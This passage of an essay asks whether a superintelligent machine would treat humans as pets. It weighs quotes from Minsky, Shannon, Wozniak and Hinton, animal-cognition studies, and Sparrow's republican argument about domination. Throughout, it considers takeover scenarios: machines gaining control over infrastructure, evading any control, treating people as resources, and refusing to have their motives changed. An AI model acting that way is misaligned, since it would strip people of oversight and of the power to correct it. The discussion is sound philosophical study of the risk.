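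A simple model shows how culture can exaggerate a difference between individuals. Suppose each generation invents 10 new skills and passes on a fixed share of all its skills to the next. The number of skills levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − the share passed on), when each generation loses as many skills as it invents.

| Share of skills passed on | Skills in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
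| 99% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 |

From the second row to the third, individuals get only a tenth better at passing on skills, but their culture becomes ten times as rich. Someone who compared only the cultures would greatly overestimate the difference between the individuals.

Deutsch has a similar view of how people came to differ from apes. In an interview with Sana Labs, he says that creativity evolved for receiving cultural knowledge, and that apes can't copy behaviour once its purpose is at all complex. If that was the decisive step, a species may be able to take it only once.

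However, a machine might take cultural accumulation further. *Superintelligence 5* lists copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds. A program that copied everything it knew to its successors would lose nothing between generations, and in the model its skills would then grow without limit. The role of culture therefore weakens the argument that bigger brains bring enormous gains, but it gives another reason to expect a large gap between machines and humans.

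More intelligence may also bring less and less benefit. One reader in the group's discussion estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He thought the main problem was that scientists can't keep up with each other's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures are rough and the reader had not published his analysis, but the disagreement matters because a machine that could read everything would be able to keep up with the research, but would find the remaining discoveries harder, just as people do.

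The step from ape to human is also a single case. It shows that increases in capacity, culture or both brought very large gains over one range, but not whether further increases would keep bringing such gains far above the human level or the gains would shrink soon after it.

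## How to judge the claim that such a machine would regard humans as pets

A machine that exceeded people in intelligence as people exceed dogs might look after them, ignore them or get rid of them, depending on what it wanted. Several famous scientists and engineers have suggested that it would keep people as pets, though some meant this as a warning and others as a hope.

### Who said it, and what they meant

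The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about an early robot, Darrach (1970) quotes him on what might happen if a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that people might never regain control and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He was describing the best outcome of a disaster, and he thought people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of such systems.

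Minsky may not have used exactly those words. Darrach also quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record his complaint that the magazine misquoted him. That complaint is usually linked to the forecast, so we can't tell from it whether he made the remark about pets. The article is careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a gloomier version to Minsky and dates it to around 1967: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets."

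Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, seemed to welcome the idea. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* repeats his remark to *Omni* magazine that he could picture a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was "rooting for the machines." TechRadar describes the remark as a warning in its headline but interprets it in the article as being about companionship and mutual love. Shannon probably didn't mean it as a warning, since he was on the machines' side, but he didn't mention love either.

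Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak both compared humans to robots' pets in 2015. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that Musk warned that superintelligent robots would treat people like "pet Labradors". Wozniak had been afraid of intelligent machines but had come to find that prospect comforting. He expected robots to be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, which includes people, and to help us because we were the "gods originally". He thought this was hundreds of years away.

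### What has to be true

For these predictions to come true, a machine would need the kind of power over people that owners have over dogs. It would also need lasting preferences about people that resemble an owner's affection for a pet.

A machine would need power over people, not just greater intelligence, to put them in the position of pets. Wolves are about as clever as dogs, and do better on some problem-solving tests, but only the pet dog depends on an owner for food and for opening the door. A machine that ran the power stations and the food supply could make people similarly dependent even if it was only slightly more intelligent than they were. A far more intelligent machine without any control would first have to use its intelligence to get it. In Minsky's scenario, people themselves had given computers control, and he thought they would then find it hard to switch the computers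 off because their society would depend on them.

A powerful machine might also be indifferent to people, just as someone who lays a patio over an ants' nest usually has nothing against ants. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) mentions Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine that uses people as raw material. Such a machine could know everything about people and still have no wish to keep them. Wozniak's argument fails here, because knowing that people are part of nature gives a machine no reason to preserve them unless it already wants to preserve nature.

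Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent machines would kill everyone, reply that a machine need not want pets at all. The origins of human affection for pets support this view. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that babies' large eyes and round heads make adults want to care for them. Many pets have these features too. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues found that when dogs and their owners gazed at each other for a long time, both had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. Machines have no infants, so they don't need feelings that evolved to protect infants.

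Developers train language models on human writing, which contains a great deal of affection for dogs and cats. A machine might learn that affection and might extend it to people. But human writing also describes killing pigs for food and poisoning rats, so a machine that copied human attitudes to less intelligent creatures could treat people as pets, livestock or pests.

A machine that did want pets might not want people as they are now. Our ancestors turned wolves into dogs, and later breeders gave pugs such flat faces that many have trouble breathing. Many owners also have their pets neutered. None of this requires disliking dogs. A machine could likewise be fond of its human pets and still decide who had children and what the children were like.

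### Why intelligence does not decide how people treat an animal

Pigs do well on tests of intelligence. In 2009 Donald Broom and his colleagues gave young pigs five hours to get used to a mirror, then hid a food bowl where they could see it only in the mirror. Seven of eight found the bowl, in an average of 23 seconds, by turning away from the mirror and going round a barrier. In 2021 Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen reported that four pigs had learned to move a cursor on a screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts, though not very accurately.

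These results don't show that pigs are more intelligent than dogs, because intelligence is hard to compare between species. But nobody has shown that dogs are enough more intelligent than pigs to explain how differently people treat them. People keep hundreds of millions of dogs as pets and slaughter more than a billion pigs a year.

Dogs' behaviour towards people is a better explanation. In another 2021 study, Paula Pérez Fraga and her colleagues gave pet pigs and pet dogs a container of food. The pigs got the food faster when they could open the container. When the animals couldn't open it, the dogs turned to the person in the room more than the pigs did. Looking to a person for help probably makes an animal more appealing as a companion, even if it would do better to keep working at the container.

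*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) says that general intelligence is strongly correlated with the moral status people perceive in animals. This may be true across species, since most people care more about chimpanzees than about prawns. But people don't apply the standard consistently. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan reported in 2016 that evidence of intelligence increased people's moral concern for tapirs and for an imaginary species, but had little effect on their concern for pigs. People who eat pork have a reason to ignore evidence that pigs are intelligent, and a machine with a use for human bodies or land might have a similar reason to ignore evidence of human intelligence.

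Attitudes to the same animal can also differ between places and change over time, even when its intelligence stays the same. In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to ban the breeding and slaughter of dogs for meat from 2027, after South Koreans had come to see dogs differently.

Pets are one possible model for our future, but livestock are a more common one. By a 2018 estimate, livestock make up about 60% of the weight of all mammals on Earth, people about 36% and wild mammals only 4%. But people keep livestock mainly for food, which a machine wouldn't need, so wild animals may be the closest comparison. People have no use for most wild animals, and how these animals fare depends largely on whether people want the land they live on. A superintelligence might leave people alone until it wanted their land or electricity.

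Even real affection might not last. Suppose a machine is fond of people but has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing interest. The chance that it will still be fond of them after a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If the yearly chance of losing interest is 0.1%, the chance that it will still be fond of them is about 90% after a century and about 37% after a thousand years. An abandoned dog may find another owner or a shelter, but people who depended on a single machine would have no one else to look after them, and might by then have forgotten how to run their own farms and power stations.

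### Hinton's model of a mother and child

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed a different model at a conference in Las Vegas. He said that the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He therefore wanted developers to give machines something like maternal instincts. He didn't think people could keep more intelligent machines submissive, because the machines would find ways around any control. But he thought a machine that cared about people as a mother cares about her child would not want to lose that feeling, because it would not want them to die.

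Babies are not quite the only example of a less intelligent being that can get a more intelligent one to serve it, since a cat can wake its owner to be fed. But a mother usually gives up far more for her child than an owner does for a pet, and she wants the child to become independent. Someone who hopes to be cared for by a machine should therefore prefer that it treat them as a parent would, rather than as a pet owner would.

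This care would be difficult to create. Natural selection favoured it in mothers because their children carry their genes, though some mothers still abandon their babies, especially when food is short. Machines have no such history, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how developers could produce the same care in them. A machine's wish to keep its motives also helps people only if those motives were right in the first place. A machine that took care to mean keeping people safely indoors would be just as reluctant to change.

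The comparison also leaves out that children grow up and usually become their parents' equals. It would be wrong for parents to treat a capable adult as a baby. If people could never catch up with the machine, they would remain children permanently, which is much closer to being pets. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's model and said developers should aim to preserve human dignity and agency.

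### Whether arguments and agreements would make a difference

Unlike dogs, people can explain what they want, object to how they are treated, and exchange promises. Language makes most of this possible, and it is one of the better candidates for a difference in kind between humans and other animals. People could therefore ask a machine to justify itself, even if it exceeded them in intelligence as they exceed dogs.

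A pessimist can answer that the machine might find our reasons as limited as we find a dog's signals. When a dog fetches its lead, its owner knows what it wants but may still decide to stay in because rain is forecast, a reason the dog cannot understand. A superintelligence might likewise predict our arguments and understand them completely, yet have considerations of its own that we could not follow.

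This answer is only partly right, because even a simple person can make a sound argument. If a five-year-old points out that there are six chairs for seven guests, even a brilliant host has to find another chair. A machine that wanted to treat people well could learn from them that it had misjudged their needs, and they could tell it far more than a dog could. But the child's remark matters only because the host wants everyone to sit down. If the machine didn't care about people, explaining their needs to it wouldn't change how it treated them.

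Bargaining might work even with a machine that didn't care about people, as long as they had something it needed. Suppose a person does work worth 10 units a day to the machine, and supplying the land and energy that person needs takes 4. If these resources have no better use, the machine gains 6 units by keeping the bargain. If it could use them to produce 50 units itself, keeping the bargain leaves it 44 units worse off, because it gets 6 instead of 50. Whether people were more useful than dogs would then matter less than whether anyone could make the machine respect their claim to the land.

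In 1751, the philosopher David Hume considered nearly the same situation. He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He thought people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. He compared this to the relation between people and animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves as similarly superior to American Indians, and had abandoned all restraints of justice in dealing with them. Both groups could speak, argue and make treaties, but many of the treaties were broken.

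The ability to argue therefore makes a better relationship possible than the one between people and dogs, but doesn't guarantee it. Many would also reject Hume's view that the weak have no claim to justice, and say that creatures who can reason are owed justice even if they can't enforce it.

### What a superior machine would owe us

How a machine would treat people is a separate question from how it ought to treat them. Most people, for example, may treat pigs worse than pigs deserve. At the end of Darrach's article, the computer-memory expert Ross Quillian hopes that people and intelligent machines will work together without conflict, but says that if they don't, people may have to choose sides. He already knows which side he would take: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." He might mean only that machines would matter too, or he might mean that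 more intelligent beings matter more.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a version of the second idea in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that animals matter morally but count for less than people because their mental capacities are less developed, and that some animals count for more than others for the same reason. It is hard to see why such a scale should stop at humans.

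The opposing view is that everyone above a certain threshold, which might be the ability to reason about what to do and to answer to others for it, has equal status. John Rawls compared such people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it although some are nearer the centre. On this view a genius and an ordinary person are equals, and a superintelligence would be their equal too.

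In a hypothetical case, a rescuer can spare either a person 30 units of harm or a machine 10. If both have equal status, the rescuer should help the person. If the machine's greater capacities make each unit of harm to it count five times as much, its 10 units count as 50, and the rescuer should help the machine.

In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that even greatly enhanced beings would probably not have a higher moral status than persons. They might reason much better than we do, but that would not obviously make them a new kind of being with stronger rights. He looked for a capacity that would raise their moral status the way personhood raises ours, and found no convincing candidate. Jeff McMahan argued the same year that it is hard to rule out a higher status if we think our own capacities place us above animals. If killing a person is worse than killing a dog because of what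 a person's mind can do, it might be worse still to kill a being whose mind was as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

Buchanan's argument is stronger if machines exceed us only in degree, because a machine that did everything people do, but faster, would just be further inside the same circle. McMahan's argument is stronger if machines could have an ability that people lack altogether, which might define a smaller circle. Buchanan's failure to think of such an ability is weak evidence that there isn't one, since a dog could not have thought of personhood either. Still, an unknown ability is no reason to give up equal rights now, because nobody could say who had it or why it mattered.

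Kagan's view has its own problem, because people also differ in mental capacity. If status rose smoothly with capacity, some people would count for less than others, which most people rightly find repugnant. Kagan suggests that in practice we should recognise only a few broad levels and put nearly everyone on the same one. That reduces the problem, but a machine much better than us at measuring minds might not need such broad levels.

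Equal status would not guarantee equal shares of resources either. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2021 that a digital mind might get far more well-being than a person from the same resources. Anyone who wanted only to maximise well-being would then give the resources to the machine, even if its well-being counted no more than ours.

A superintelligence might also have no moral status. The functional definition of intelligence leaves out experience, so a machine could meet it without being able to suffer or enjoy anything. Shiller thinks current AI systems have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. A machine without moral status could still have all the power over humans that an owner has over a dog.

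### Sparrow's objection to a kind master

Sparrow thinks that even if a superintelligence were kind to us, we would be its slaves. In his view, the usual worry about whether such machines would be friendly therefore misses the main problem. He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom.

According to Pettit, to be free is to live without domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it uses this power kindly or not at all. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering agent to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. For example, a dog's owner can shut the garden door whenever he likes, whether or not the dog wants to go out. An owner who always leaves the door open has the same power.

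This differs from the more familiar idea of negative liberty, under which people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. A slave whose master never gives an order would be free in that sense, but not in Pettit's.

Republicans accept some kinds of power. A democratic government interferes with its citizens by taxing them, but they can challenge its decisions in public and remove it. Sparrow says power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give reasons that citizens accept and must lose their power if they fail to. A superintelligence might listen to our reasons, but if it could defeat every attempt to limit it, we couldn't make it act on them.

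Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. People who lived with a superintelligence would know that their safety depended on its goodwill, and would have good reason to try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us. He thinks many women and many employees will recognise the strain of anticipating a more powerful person's moods.

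One reply is that a friendly machine could carry out our decisions, as a civil service carries out a parliament's. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks we would still be at the machine's mercy if it obeyed only because it wanted to.

Its designers might instead guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he argues that a machine that could harm us if it wanted to would still dominate us, so its designers would have to make it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence. He also doubts that such a machine would be an agent at all, or "genuinely" intelligent. The functional definition does not support this last doubt, because it measures how well a machine pursues a goal, not whether the machine can choose a different one. He has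 a more serious, practical worry that a machine that could never change its motives would also keep any mistake its designers had made about what is good for us.

Critics of republicanism argue that it makes freedom impossible even without machines. The philosopher Thomas Simpson pointed out in 2017 that any large enough group of citizens could join together and overpower the rest. If the mere ability to interfere is domination, everyone is always dominated by everyone else. Republicans can answer that such a group would have to organise itself first, and that laws and customs make this difficult. A single superintelligence would not have to persuade anyone to join it, so this answer doesn't show that people would be free from its domination.

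Several superintelligences might keep one another in check, much as people do when they report a neighbour to the police for cruelty to a pet. But dogs don't write the laws on animal cruelty and can't object if people repeal them. Likewise, people might be safer from each machine if there were several, and still have no power over all of them together.

A different objection is that Sparrow gives too little weight to the other limits on people's lives. Suppose a person wants to do 100 things. Without the machine, illness and poverty prevent 40 of them. With it, she can do 99, and the machine forbids one. She has gained a great deal of negative liberty, although by Pettit's standard she now has a master. Many people with a serious illness would accept that exchange. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets, but insists that this would be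 a threat and not a promise. His argument therefore shows that living under a kind superintelligence would involve a serious loss of freedom, but not that this loss would always outweigh the benefits.

He also suggests that researchers prefer to discuss friendliness because some of their funding comes from very rich people and companies, whose own power republicans would question. This may explain why the field neglected domination, but it is not evidence that his conclusion is right.

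The loss would probably be worse for people than it is for dogs. A well-treated dog has most of what it wants and does not try to govern itself. People make long-term plans, argue about how to live and resent being ruled without a say. The abilities that set them apart from dogs would therefore make it harder for them to be happy as pets.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. This follows only if stopping is possible and would not lead to something worse. A country that stopped alone might end up controlled by a machine built elsewhere, and Minsky was already worried in 1970 that the Russians were only about three years behind.
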